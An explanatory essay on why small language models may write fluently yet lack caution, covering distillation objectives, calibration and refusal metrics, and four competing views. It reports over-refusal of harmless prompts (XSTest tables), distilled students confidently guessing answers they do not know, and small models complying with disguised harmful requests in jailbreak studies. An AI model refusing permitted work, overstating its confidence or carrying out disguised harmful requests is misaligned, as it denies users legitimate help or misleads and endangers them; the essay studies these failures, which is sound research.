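# Fluency and Caution in Small Language Models

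## How small models become fluent and how their caution is measured

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. Everything it has learned is stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a model's size usually means its number of parameters. The largest open models now have more than a trillion. A small language model has few enough to run on a phone or a similarly modest device. The boundary isn't fixed, but about 5 billion parameters is sensible, and models of 7 to 9 billion make a useful comparison just above it.

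Developers often train small models on the output of larger ones and then tune them heavily to follow instructions. The resulting models write clear and orderly answers, but it is less obvious that this training also teaches them to doubt an answer that is probably wrong, or to judge which requests they should turn down. If small models do become fluent before they become cautious, there is a case for scaling up the data that teaches caution separately from the data that teaches skill. Testing that idea requires knowing how developers train these models and what the usual measurements of caution can detect.

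### What counts as small, and where small models run

Google released E2B and E4B, the two smallest models in its Gemma 4 family, in April 2026, according to Gangwar's *Google's latest on-device AI model is custom-made for your laptop* (2026). The Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists 2.3 billion "effective" parameters for E2B and 4.5 billion for E4B, but the totals are 5 billion and 8 billion. E4B therefore counts as small only by its effective parameters. Most of the difference between the two counts comes from lookup tables that hold extra numbers for each token at each layer. These tables take up storage but need little computation.

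On a phone, memory is the tighter limit. The text part of E2B takes up 4.6 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits, reduces that to 0.8 gigabytes. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 still needs 19.2 gigabytes after quantization. Semiconductor Engineering's *Small Language Models Create New Security Risks* warns that quantization reduces accuracy. The Gemma Team, which prepared its models for quantization during training, reports minimal loss of quality. Google has since adapted E2B to the chip in its Pixel phones. In *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone*, Bonggolto (2026) lists trip planning, recipe suggestions and smart-home control among its offline uses.

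Apple has a more conventional small model, AFM 3 Core, with 3 billion parameters. Its larger sibling, AFM 3 Core Advanced, keeps 20 billion parameters in the device's flash storage and uses only 1 to 4 billion of them at a time. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes Alibaba's new model, which has 35 billion parameters in total, as intended for local deployment. Running on a user's own device is therefore becoming a less reliable sign that a model is small. Two of the three models that PrismML (2026) released in October are well within the limit, at 2 and 4 billion parameters. They derive from Alibaba's earlier Qwen3.5 and are ternary, meaning that each weight takes one of three values.

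The newest family is Olmicro, which the research institute Ai2 released on 30 November 2026. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, whose training data, code and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints are all open to anyone studying how such models learn.

It is hard to say how many people use small models. Farabet and Lacombe (2026), in *Inside the Gemmaverse*, celebrate a billion downloads of Gemma models, but that figure covers every size. Small models run on a wide range of devices. Semiconductor Engineering mentions phones, driver-assistance systems, smart doorbells and robotic arms, the last with models of perhaps 70 million parameters. It also quotes Dana Neustadter of the chip-design company Synopsys, who points out that models on people's own devices mostly lack the professional IT management that protects a server. A developer who hosts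 a chatbot can add filters and watch for misuse, but on a doorbell the model's own caution may be most of the protection.

### From raw text to an assistant

Training begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict each next token in a very large amount of text. If the model gave probability *q* to the token that came next, its loss for that token is −log *q*, which is near zero when *q* is close to 1 and grows without limit as *q* approaches 0. The average of these losses over the text is the cross-entropy loss, which training reduces by making small changes to the parameters.

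Ai2 pre-trained the Olmicro models on between 423 billion and 5.07 trillion tokens, depending on size. It then trained them on 100 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text, and on another 100 billion to extend the length of input they can handle. The smallest model took about a day on one machine with eight graphics processors, and the largest took about a week on sixteen such machines. Even the 275-million-parameter model answers multiple-choice questions well above chance.

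Pre-training produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. The Olmicro models are all base models. Given a question, a base model may answer it or may write more questions, because questions in exam papers are often followed by other questions. It does not consistently help with requests or decline them.

Instruction tuning supplies those habits. Developers collect requests paired with good responses and train the base model on them, usually with the same cross-entropy loss. They also wrap each conversation in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The examples shape how the assistant behaves. For Gemma 4, including its small models, the developers removed examples with unsafe or toxic responses and included examples that encourage hedging, attribution to the supplied text, and refusals meant to reduce made-up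 facts. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* credits these additions with better factuality scores and reports no loss on other measures.

The report's benchmark scores, all from versions that write out their reasoning before answering, show roughly how unevenly the other abilities shrink with size. On IFEval, which checks whether a response follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a required length, E2B scores 94.6 and the 31-billion-parameter model scores 98.9. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, E2B scores 43.4 and the larger model scores 84.3. A reader who judges answers by their form would therefore hardly notice the small model's loss of knowledge. However, on IFBench, which uses less familiar instructions, E2B scores 38 against 76, so its ability to follow instructions depends partly on training with similar ones.

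Preference training usually follows. People, or another model standing in for them, compare two responses to the same request and pick the better one. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model that gives each response a score *r*, chosen so that the probability of preferring response A to response B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

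They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. Direct preference optimization skips the separate reward model and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Both methods teach the model to produce what the judges preferred, so they encourage an honest "I'm not sure" only if the judges preferred it. Judges who cannot check an answer have little reason to favor that response.

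Apple followed this general order, using supervised fine-tuning and several stages of reinforcement learning after pre-training, then compressing the models for its devices. Its graders, who assessed truthfulness among other things, preferred AFM 3 Core's text responses on 45.6 percent of prompts and the 2025 model's on 23.3 percent. This is good evidence that the assistant improved, but it cannot show whether the assistant's confidence tracks its accuracy. A model's answers can improve without its confidence becoming a better guide to which ones are wrong.

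### Three kinds of distillation

Distillation trains a student model to reproduce the behaviour of a teacher, usually a larger model. Developers can use it at almost any stage of training, and the three main methods give the student different information about the teacher's uncertainty.

The simplest form of distillation trains the student on the teacher's written answers to a large number of requests, as if a person had written them. This needs no access to the teacher beyond its output, which makes it cheap and popular. But the text records only the tokens the teacher chose. Suppose the teacher, asked for the year of some event, puts 60 percent probability on 1912 and 40 percent on 1913. If it writes "1912", the text doesn't show that 1913 was almost as likely.

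Distillation from token probabilities keeps the alternative. The student sees the teacher's whole distribution over possible next tokens, which researchers call soft targets, in contrast to the hard label of a single correct token. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, used a typical form of the loss to train students of 2 to 3 billion parameters from teachers of 7 to 9 billion:

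$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{KD}}$$

$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\log q(y \mid x), \qquad L_{\text{KD}} = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}$$

Here *x* is the request, *p* is the teacher's probability and *q* is the student's. The cross-entropy term trains the student towards a reference answer in the dataset. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they differ more. The weight α balances the two terms, and Budathoki and colleagues set it to 0.5.

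The weight α affects how confident the student becomes. If the reference answer is 1912 in the earlier example, where the teacher is split 60 to 40, cross-entropy alone is lowest when the student puts 100 percent on 1912, and the KL term alone is lowest when the student matches the teacher's 60 percent. With α at 0.5, the combined loss is lowest at 80 percent, so a student that fits this example perfectly ends up more confident than its teacher. The effect may be weaker over a large dataset, since reference answers to similar questions will sometimes disagree and pull the average down. Still, the loss contains no term for whether the student itself knows the answer, and the claim that distillation passes on unearned confidence starts from this omission.

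The third method is on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the response and the teacher scores each token of it. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* explains the attraction: the 2026 paper notes that imitation of teacher-written text lets errors compound. A student that has only ever read the teacher's flawless solutions has no practice at recovering from its own slips. On-policy training puts it in the situations it actually creates. The usual objective, as *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) states it, is

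$$\min_q \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where *y*<sub>&lt;t</sub> is the part of the response already written. The student's distribution now comes first inside the divergence, so this is the reverse KL, and the formula above for soft targets is the forward KL.

Computing it exactly means comparing two probabilities for every entry in the vocabulary at every position, and Gemma 4's vocabulary has 262,000 entries. Most implementations therefore look only at the token the student picked, according to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026). Each such token gets the score

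$$A_t = \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the student gave its token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.1, the score is about −1.6 and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher would have given it 0.9, the score is about +0.6 and training makes the token more likely.

Forward and reverse KL differ when the teacher splits its probability between answers. If the student puts all its probability on 1912 and none on 1913, the forward KL is infinite, because the teacher gives 1913 40 percent, while the reverse KL is only log(1/0.6), or about 0.5. *Muted Distillation* (2026) makes the general point that reverse KL penalises a student for placing probability where the teacher does not, but lets it drop options that the teacher keeps. A student able to match its teacher exactly would do so under either version. A small student often cannot,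 and reverse KL then allows it to put all its probability on one answer and drop the other.

Caution is also harder to teach when training scores only the tokens that the student picked. If the student never writes "I don't know", training never directly raises the probability of that phrase. The teacher can still lower the probability of what the student wrote in its place, which helps indirectly but may be slow.

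### Two kinds of caution

Caution in a language model covers two abilities. The first is knowing its own limits. This means being less confident on questions it more often gets wrong, and abstaining when a guess would be no better than chance. A model abstains by saying that it doesn't know or that the information is insufficient. The second ability is refusal judgement, which means declining harmful requests while answering harmless ones, including those that only look harmful. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" is a harmless question about stopping a computer program.

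Whether a model should answer an obscure history question or abstain depends on what that model knows. A teacher with 9 billion parameters may be right to answer when its student with 2 billion should abstain, so a copied example can be correct for one and wrong for the other. But whether a model should refuse to help someone make a poison depends on the request and hardly at all on the model's size, so refusals should, at least in principle, copy from teacher to student more cleanly than abstentions.

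The word "refusal" is used for two different behaviors. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, in its passage on made-up facts, uses it mostly for a model declining to answer when it doesn't know, while elsewhere in the field it means declining a harmful request. A model could be good at one and poor at the other, and researchers measure them with different tools.

### Measuring confidence

A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with how often it is right, so that answers given with 70 percent confidence turn out correct about 70 percent of the time. The standard summary is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, often ten groups of equal width, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each:

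$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

*N* is the number of answers, *M* the number of groups and |*B*<sub>m</sub>| the number of answers in group *m*. The Brier score skips the grouping and averages the squared distance between each confidence *f*<sub>i</sub> and the outcome *o*<sub>i</sub>, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

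$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. The overconfidence gap, a cruder measure, is mean confidence minus accuracy. It shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident on average, but overconfidence on some questions can cancel underconfidence on others.

ECE and the Brier score both penalize a badly overconfident model, such as one that answers 100 questions, states 90 percent confidence every time and gets 50 right. All its answers fall in one group, with confidence 0.90 and accuracy 0.50, so its ECE is 0.40. Each of the 50 right answers contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the Brier score and each of the 50 wrong ones contributes (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, for an average of 0.41.

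Another model that gets the same 50 right but states 50 percent every time has an ECE of exactly 0 and a Brier score of 0.25. It is perfectly calibrated by definition, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust because it is the same for all of them. A model that states 90 percent on the questions it gets right and 10 percent on those it gets wrong has an ECE of 0.10, because its confidence is 10 points too low on the right answers and 10 points too high on the wrong ones. On ECE alone, it ranks below the model that always states 50 percent.

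| Stated confidence (50 of 100 right) | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Result if the model abstains below 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on everything | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.5 | 100 answers, 50 wrong |
| 50% on everything | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | no answers |
| 90% when right, 10% when wrong | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 50 answers, none wrong |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It measures only how well the confidence percentages separate right answers from wrong ones, which is what matters for abstention, and not whether the percentages are accurate.

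The Brier score also improves with separation, but it depends on accuracy too. A model that is right 90 percent of the time and assigns 90 percent confidence to every answer has a Brier score of 0.09, even though its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Larger models are usually more accurate, so a better Brier score for the larger of two models does not establish that its confidence is a better guide to which of its answers are right.

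All these numbers also depend on how a researcher extracts the model's confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares four methods. For the instruction-tuned Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, in its normal chat format and on the general-knowledge test MMLU, the ECE was 0.24 when confidence was read from the probabilities of the answer letters A to D. It was 0.21 when the model was asked whether an answer was correct and the probability of "true" was taken as its confidence. It was 0.65 when the model was asked for a percentage, and 0.54 when it was asked for a phrase between "very low" and "very high", which was then converted to a number.

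Those values can't be compared directly with the worked example, or with any ECE computed only on chosen answers, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues collected a confidence for each of the four options, and only a quarter of the options are correct. A model that gave every option 90 percent confidence would have an ECE of 0.65, close to the real model's score for stated percentages. The test is demanding but arguably fair, since a model that could identify the correct answer would not also give high confidence to the other three.

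### Measuring refusal

Refusal judgement needs two rates, because there are two ways to get it wrong. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests, plain or disguised, that the model carries out. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{harmful requests carried out}}{\text{harmful requests tested}}, \qquad \text{Over-refusal} = \frac{\text{harmless requests refused}}{\text{harmless requests tested}}$$

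An ASR depends heavily on the requests and on the judge, usually another model, that decides whether a response counts as compliance. Budathoki and colleagues tested their student models as released, before distillation. Qwen-2.5-3B carried out none of the requests in the AdvBench test, 18 percent of those in HarmBench and 36 percent of those in SORRY-Bench. Someone who saw only the AdvBench figure would think the model refused every harmful request. A small model may also agree to a harmful request but produce something useless, which a judge that looks for a working answer will count as safe.

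The bigger problem with using ASR alone is that a model can lower it simply by refusing more requests, harmless ones included. A model that refuses everything has an ASR of 0 and an over-refusal rate of 100 percent, and one that answers everything has the reverse. If a model ignores the content of requests and refuses a random share *r* of them, its over-refusal rate is *r* and its ASR is 1 − *r*, assuming it carries out what it accepts, so the two always add up to 100 percent. Training that only makes such a model more reluctant raises its over-refusal rate by as much as it lowers its ASR, which looks like progress to anyone who reports only ASR.

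A model shows judgement when its ASR and its rate of refusing harmless requests add up to less than 100 percent. Suppose one model has an ASR of 5 percent and refuses 60 percent of harmless requests that look harmful, while another has an ASR of 15 percent and refuses 5 percent of them. A developer worried about catastrophic misuse might reasonably choose the first model for its lower ASR. But its error rates add up to 65 percent, compared with 20 percent for the second, so it is much worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The choice of harmless requests also matters. Almost any model will answer a request for a soup recipe, so only harmless requests that look harmful test its judgement.

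Ordinary measures of usefulness can miss refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Budathoki and colleagues pair ASR with ROUGE-L, which measures how much a response's wording overlaps with a reference answer on everyday instructions. A student model would score lower on ROUGE-L if it started refusing those instructions, but might not if it started refusing questions about killing Python processes.

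A model that assigns 50 percent confidence to every answer and a model that refuses every request can each get a perfect score on one measure without distinguishing between cases, which caution requires. A low expected calibration error (ECE) is therefore evidence of caution only alongside a measure of separation such as AUROC, and a low attack success rate (ASR) only alongside an over-refusal rate on requests that are hard to classify.

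## Four views on why small models may lack caution

The right response to a small model that writes well but shows little caution depends on the cause. If the model copied a confident manner from a better-informed teacher model, training it on more of the teacher's answers won't help. If it is too weak to predict the consequences of a request, the developer needs a larger model. If its training left caution out, the right data could add it. And if the model could do little damage in any case, the developer may have better uses for the money.

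Researchers and companies defend all four positions, and many hold more than one. Imitation, ability, recipe and containment are convenient names for them.

### The imitation view

By early 2023 developers had found a cheap way to improve open models. They trained a smaller model to reproduce answers collected from a stronger system such as ChatGPT, which is the simplest kind of distillation. Vicuna was one such model, and its developers put its quality at 90 percent of ChatGPT's. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested how much of the stronger system's ability these smaller models acquire. They trained three base models (GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion) on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT data, including about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online.

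About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70 percent of the imitators' answers as at least as good as ChatGPT's. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends.

Results were very different on benchmarks with known answers. On Natural Questions, which tests factual knowledge about subjects in Wikipedia, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 17 before the imitation training and 10 after it. The 13-billion-parameter model fell from 20 to 15, and ChatGPT scored 31. More imitation data also did not improve scores on tests of general knowledge or programming, but a larger base model did.

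The imitators had mainly picked up ChatGPT's style. GPT-4 judged 57 percent of LLaMA's outputs authoritative in tone before imitation training and 99 percent after only 20 million tokens. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA originally did the same 13 percent of the time. After 150 million tokens, it did so 81 percent of the time, close to the 83 percent agreement between two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt. In one example, asked how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another, ChatGPT and the imitator both write an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct and the imitator's is wrong throughout.

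The lower scores probably overstate the loss of knowledge. Natural Questions gives credit only for an exact match with the reference answer, which suits a terse model better than a chatty one, and Gudibande and colleagues suspect that conversational training conflicts with the benchmarks. They also trained the models on about 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test. Scores rose to 22 and 27, though some of that gain may also be due to format. They measured the models' tone but not their calibration. Still, the tone became almost uniformly authoritative while accuracy did not improve, and the answers impressed raters who lacked the time or expertise to check them.

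Gudibande and colleagues start from the idea that a model gets its knowledge in pre-training and that later training mostly teaches it to draw on that knowledge. Suppose the teacher's answer includes the year of an obscure treaty, which the student never learned. The student can't lower its loss on this example by recalling the year, but it can by learning to answer such questions with a definite year. After thousands of similar examples, it gives a year whether or not it has learned the right one. Imitating a better-informed model therefore risks training the student "to guess or hallucinate its answers", a point they credit to John Schulman, Leo Gao and Yoav Goldberg.

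*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Salesforce, restates the view for on-policy distillation: "Capability transfers by imitation, but confidence cannot safely transfer across asymmetric information states". In the methods they study, the teacher sees privileged context, such as a worked solution, that the student will not have in use. The student learns to sound as sure as the teacher without the information that made the teacher sure. Their remedy still has the student imitate the teacher's reasoning, but sets the confidence target by how often the student itself gets the question right.

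Student size should affect these gaps differently. ChatGPT had more knowledge in its parameters than its imitators, so a larger student should narrow the gap. Zhang and colleagues use the same model as teacher and student, and the teacher's only advantage is the extra text in its prompt, which a larger student would still lack. They report mean confidence close to 100 percent for students of every size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, which is hard to reconcile with the view that models express more doubt as they get larger.

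A student model should still copy refusals more easily than expressions of doubt, and Gudibande and colleagues found some support for this. As they added imitation data, the models' outputs became less toxic, which they attribute to the models learning to decline prompts much as ChatGPT does. But a student could also copy the style of a refusal without learning to judge which requests to refuse. It would then refuse requests that resemble the teacher's examples, including some harmless ones, and fail to refuse harmful requests phrased in unfamiliar words.

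The imitation view would be much weaker if students were no more overconfident than equally accurate models of the same size trained without a teacher. It would also be weaker if the overconfidence existed before distillation. The models in the Salesforce experiments had already been instruction-tuned, and they were overconfident by 32 to 59 percentage points before distillation began. Earlier teachers may explain some of that overconfidence, but so may ordinary instruction tuning.

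### The ability view

To judge a request, a model has to work out what the user is asking for, foresee what the answer could do, and weigh that against the innocent reasons someone might have for asking. According to the ability view, small models are bad at this for the same reason they are bad at graduate-level science, which is that they have less capacity for it. In *Behind the Tip of Efficiency*, Yi, Cong and colleagues (2025) compared 13 models of up to 4 billion parameters with three of 7 or 8 billion and concluded that the security of small language models "tends to degrade as their scale decreases". They add that small models usually put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness because their capacity is limited, but they don't test this claim.

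This view is most persuasive on over-refusal. A model that has learned little more than an association between "kill" and violence will refuse to explain how to kill a Python process. It may also answer a dangerous request that contains no alarming word. To avoid both errors, a model has to respond to the meaning of a request, which larger models do better.

A similar argument applies to ignorance, which Yi and colleagues did not study. To say "I don't know" at the right moment, a model needs an internal signal that distinguishes a well-learned fact from a plausible guess. If that signal becomes clearer as models grow, AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, should rise with size even when training stays the same.

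Ability can also make a model more dangerous, because a model has to understand a disguised request before it can carry it out. A simple formula shows the effect:

$$\text{ASR} = u\,(1 - r)$$

Here *u* is the share of disguised harmful requests that the model understands well enough to carry out, and *r* is the share of those that it refuses. In an invented example, a weak model that understands 20 percent of the requests and refuses none has an ASR of 20 percent. A better model that understands 80 percent and refuses 30 percent of those has an ASR of 56 percent. A strong model that understands them all and refuses 90 percent has an ASR of 10 percent. ASR is highest for the middle model, and that peak may not lie above 5 billion parameters.

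Some of the weakest models in the study by Yi and colleagues appeared to resist certain disguised requests, but their replies were often meaningless phrases unrelated to the request. Yi and colleagues write that this apparent robustness "does not stem from inherent security mechanisms".

The ability view is therefore hard to refute with ASR alone, because it fits both an ASR that falls with model size and one that rises for a while before falling. A fairer test would put harmless requests into the same disguises and count a harmful request only if the model had shown that it could read the disguise. If the ability view is right, larger models should do better on that test across the whole range of sizes.

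Some evidence already counts against the simple version of the ability view. Yi and colleagues say that size "is not the primary factor" when requests are plain, and within their Qwen and Llama 3.2 families the larger models complied with disguised requests more often. The strongest evidence against the view would be a small model that, after suitable training, matched a much larger one on both ASR and over-refusal. If the ability view is right, extra safety data would mostly teach a small model to refuse more, so its over-refusal rate would rise nearly as fast as its ASR fell.

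### The recipe view

Proponents of the recipe view start from the fact that models of similar size can behave very differently. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) found almost no correlation between size and average vulnerability across 59 models with at most 5 billion parameters. They conclude that robustness depends more on "training details" than on size.

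They describe two ways a developer can unintentionally make a model less cautious. Preference training that rewards general helpfulness can weaken refusals the model learned earlier if the preference data contain few harmful requests. Distillation can have a similar effect if a teacher model's worked math solutions contain no examples of recognizing a harmful request, because the student may learn to treat every request as a problem to solve. Yi and colleagues also blame distillation data that lack safety examples, so the ability and recipe views share some supporters.

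Wang and colleagues describe their analysis of causes as largely observational. The public models they compare differ in pre-training data and design as well as in safety training, and developers don't disclose all of these details. A company that pays for careful safety data probably pays for careful pre-training data too, so it is hard to tell which of the two produced the caution.

Microsoft's Phi-3 models, released in April 2024, show the recipe view in practice. The smallest, Phi-3-mini, has 3.8 billion parameters. Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, describe a "break-fix" cycle with five stages:

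1. The developers assemble safety data. They start from public datasets, with some of the responses rewritten by GPT-4, and add new examples aimed at known weaknesses.
2. They mix these data with ordinary preference data and use the mixture in both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization.
3. They test the resulting versions for safety and general quality, and choose the most promising.
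4. An independent red team, whose job is to find a model's weaknesses by attacking it, tries to obtain harmful content. Its members play both ordinary users who simply ask and more determined ones who use known techniques.
5. The developers identify what went wrong and return to the first stage.

They repeated this several times. On prompts from the red team, the finished models produced 75 percent less harmful content on average than versions without the safety training. This is a large reduction, but the red team's findings had also guided the choice of training data, so it is better evidence that the cycle repairs faults the red team has found than that the models will be cautious about something new.

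The public test XSTest, with 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones, gives a more balanced picture. The last column below shows the sum of each model's two error rates, which would be 100 for a model that refused at random.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Sum of the two error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 2.7 | 1.5% | 0.4% | 98.9 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 | 75.0% | 23.2% | 48.2 |
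| Phi-3-small | 7 | 96.5% | 26.4% | 29.9 |
| Phi-3-medium | 14 | 79.0% | 12.4% | 33.4 |
| Mistral | 7 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 96.8 |
| Gemma | 7 | 95.5% | 21.6% | 26.1 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 8 | 81.5% | 2.4% | 20.9 |

The comparison between Phi-3-mini and Mistral is the best argument here for the recipe view. Phi-3-mini is about half Mistral's size, yet it was far better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, while Mistral answered nearly everything. But Phi-3-mini also refused almost a quarter of the harmless prompts. Haider and colleagues describe a trade-off in which models that refuse more harmful prompts also refuse more harmless ones. Llama 3 Instruct did better on both counts, refusing more of the harmful prompts than Phi-3-mini and only about a tenth as many of the harmless ones. However, it has 8 billion parameters, so its results don't show that a small model could do the same.

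The three Phi-3 models had the same kind of safety training, so comparing them gives a rough test of what size adds. In conversations where GPT-4 tried to make them abandon that training, 11 to 12 percent of responses were at least slightly harmful at every size. Another test asked the models to reason from a supplied text and scored their answers from 0 (fully supported by the text) to 4 (unsupported). The score improved with size, from 0.60 for the smallest model to 0.30 and then 0.21. Good training may therefore make up for small size more easily in refusals than in limiting a model to claims it has grounds to make. This is only weak evidence, since it comes from three models and includes no direct measure of confidence.

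Other results fit more than one view. The later Phi-3.5-mini refused 88 percent of harmful prompts in German but only 60 percent in Japanese. The gap could come from a shortage of safety examples in Japanese, which would fit the recipe view, or from the model's weaker Japanese, which would fit the ability view.

To refute the recipe view, a developer would have to give models of several sizes the same training, including the same safety data, and find that the small ones still made many more errors of both kinds. Large differences among models of one size show that training matters, but not that it can make up for everything a small model lacks.

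### The containment view

The containment view is about the consequences of lacking caution, so it is compatible with any account of the cause. People who hold it can accept that small models lack caution and still doubt that this matters much. They rely on two separate arguments, one about what a weak model can contribute to harm and the other about the software around the model.

A model that agrees to help with something dangerous does harm only if its help is useful. Wang and colleagues found that weaker small models often answered harmful requests with repetitive text that lacked practical detail. The added risk also depends on what is already available. Haider and colleagues judged that releasing Phi-3 would make no meaningful difference to overall risk, because larger models and other open information already existed.

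Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, the model card for its 1 and 3 billion parameter models released in September 2024, applies the first argument to the most serious risks. Meta had tested whether its larger, earlier Llama 3.1 models, with up to 405 billion parameters, could help with chemical and biological weapons and with cyberattacks. It treated those tests as covering the small models too, because the small models are less capable. The tests give a reasonable upper limit on how much help a small model could provide, but they can't show how readily it would provide that help.

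Meta also writes in the card that Llama models "are not designed to be deployed in isolation" and that developers should add protections such as Llama Guard, a separate model that screens requests and responses. The company warns that systems built on smaller models for phones and similar devices will have a "different alignment profile and safety/helpfulness tradeoff". For these it recommends a lighter safeguard, either the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3-1B or a version adapted to mobile devices.

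Meta still tries to build caution into the small models themselves. Its developers gave them the same safety measures as Llama 3 and included borderline requests in the training data to reduce needless refusals. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* goes further and promises that the quantized small models have "the same levels of trust and safety" as other Llama models because Meta used its own data and frameworks to train and evaluate them. This is the recipe view, and it is in tension with the card's warning about a different trade-off.

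The second argument applies naturally to agents, systems in which a language model carries out a task in several steps, often by calling other programs. Belcak and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, a position paper from Nvidia, argue that most of those steps are narrow and repetitive, so a small model can handle them. They describe an agent as a "heavily instructed and externally choreographed gateway to a language model". The surrounding code controls the model's input and what happens to its output, and the system can call a large model for general reasoning or open conversation.

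Their argument is based on cost and convenience, not refusal. They estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. But the arrangement they recommend would also limit the damage from poor judgement. A model that only converts delivery addresses into a standard format has few opportunities to give dangerous advice. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, explicitly assigns most of the work to small models and has large ones take over for the hardest cases, including "safety-critical judgment requiring nuanced understanding".

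That division depends on some part of the system recognizing hard cases. If the small model decides when to hand over a question, its confidence must fall when it is likely to be wrong, and it is unclear whether small models can do this. A model that is 95 percent sure of every answer would never hand one over. Zhang and colleagues list routing uncertain questions to larger models as a future use for small models with better calibration. A separate program could do the routing, but it too would have to recognize difficult or harmful requests.

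The argument from weakness applies to misuse but hardly at all to honest error. A weak model makes more mistakes than a strong one, and a confident wrong answer about a drug dose can hurt a user who meant no harm. Some kinds of misuse, such as harassment, also require little skill. Small models are improving, too. Belcak and colleagues argue that the SmolLM2 family, whose largest member has 1.7 billion parameters, performs about as well as models with 70 billion did two years earlier. If they are right that small models are good enough for real work, there is less reason to assume those models are too weak to do harm.

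The most serious objection concerns models that run offline on a user's own device. Wang and colleagues point out that misuse is much harder to trace on a phone with no connection than on a company's servers, and that the device may lack the resources for a powerful filter. In Meta's test on an Android phone, a quantized version of the 1-billion-parameter model occupied 1.9 gigabytes of memory, and a guard model of the same size could need about as much again unless the developer compresses it further. Offline use also removes the safeguards that a hosting company would supply, though Belcak and colleagues count it among the advantages of small models because it gives users faster responses and more control over their data.

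An outside safeguard is also easy to leave out when someone downloads only the model. Caution trained into the parameters is included in the download. A determined owner can retrain an open model until it stops refusing, but most users will never try.

### Where the views part

| View | Calibration | Refusal | Model size | Safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The student sounds as sure as its teacher, however often it is wrong | Familiar refusals copy well; judgement in new cases copies less well | Helps if the student lacks knowledge, but not if the teacher sees extra information | Must reflect what the student itself gets right and wrong |
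| Ability | Confidence separates right from wrong answers better as models grow | Both error rates fall with size, once models understand the requests | The main cause | Makes small models refuse more without judging much better |
| Recipe | Depends on whether training rewarded honest doubt | Varies widely among models of one size | Matters little if the training is the same | Can make a small model cautious |
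| Containment | Matters less where a person or a larger model checks the answer | ASR overstates the harm that a weak model does | Smaller models give less useful help with harm | May be worth less than filters and outside checks |

The ability and recipe views differ on whether a small model can have both a low ASR and a low over-refusal rate. Even if one did, it would still be unclear how much data that took. If a model with 1 billion parameters needs ten times as many safety examples as one with 8 billion to reach the same two rates, then both training and size matter, and developers would have reason to use more safety data for smaller models.

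The imitation and recipe views both attribute the lack of caution to training, but they differ on whether a larger model can supply the missing examples. On the recipe view, a large model with good judgement could write them, including examples of when to say "I don't know". On the imitation view, this works for refusals but fails for abstentions, because the larger model's "I don't know" answers reflect the limits of its own knowledge rather than the small model's. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a small model, one on abstentions copied from a larger model and the other on abstentions chosen from the small model's own mistakes, and comparing how well each copy separates questions it can answer correctly from those it can't.

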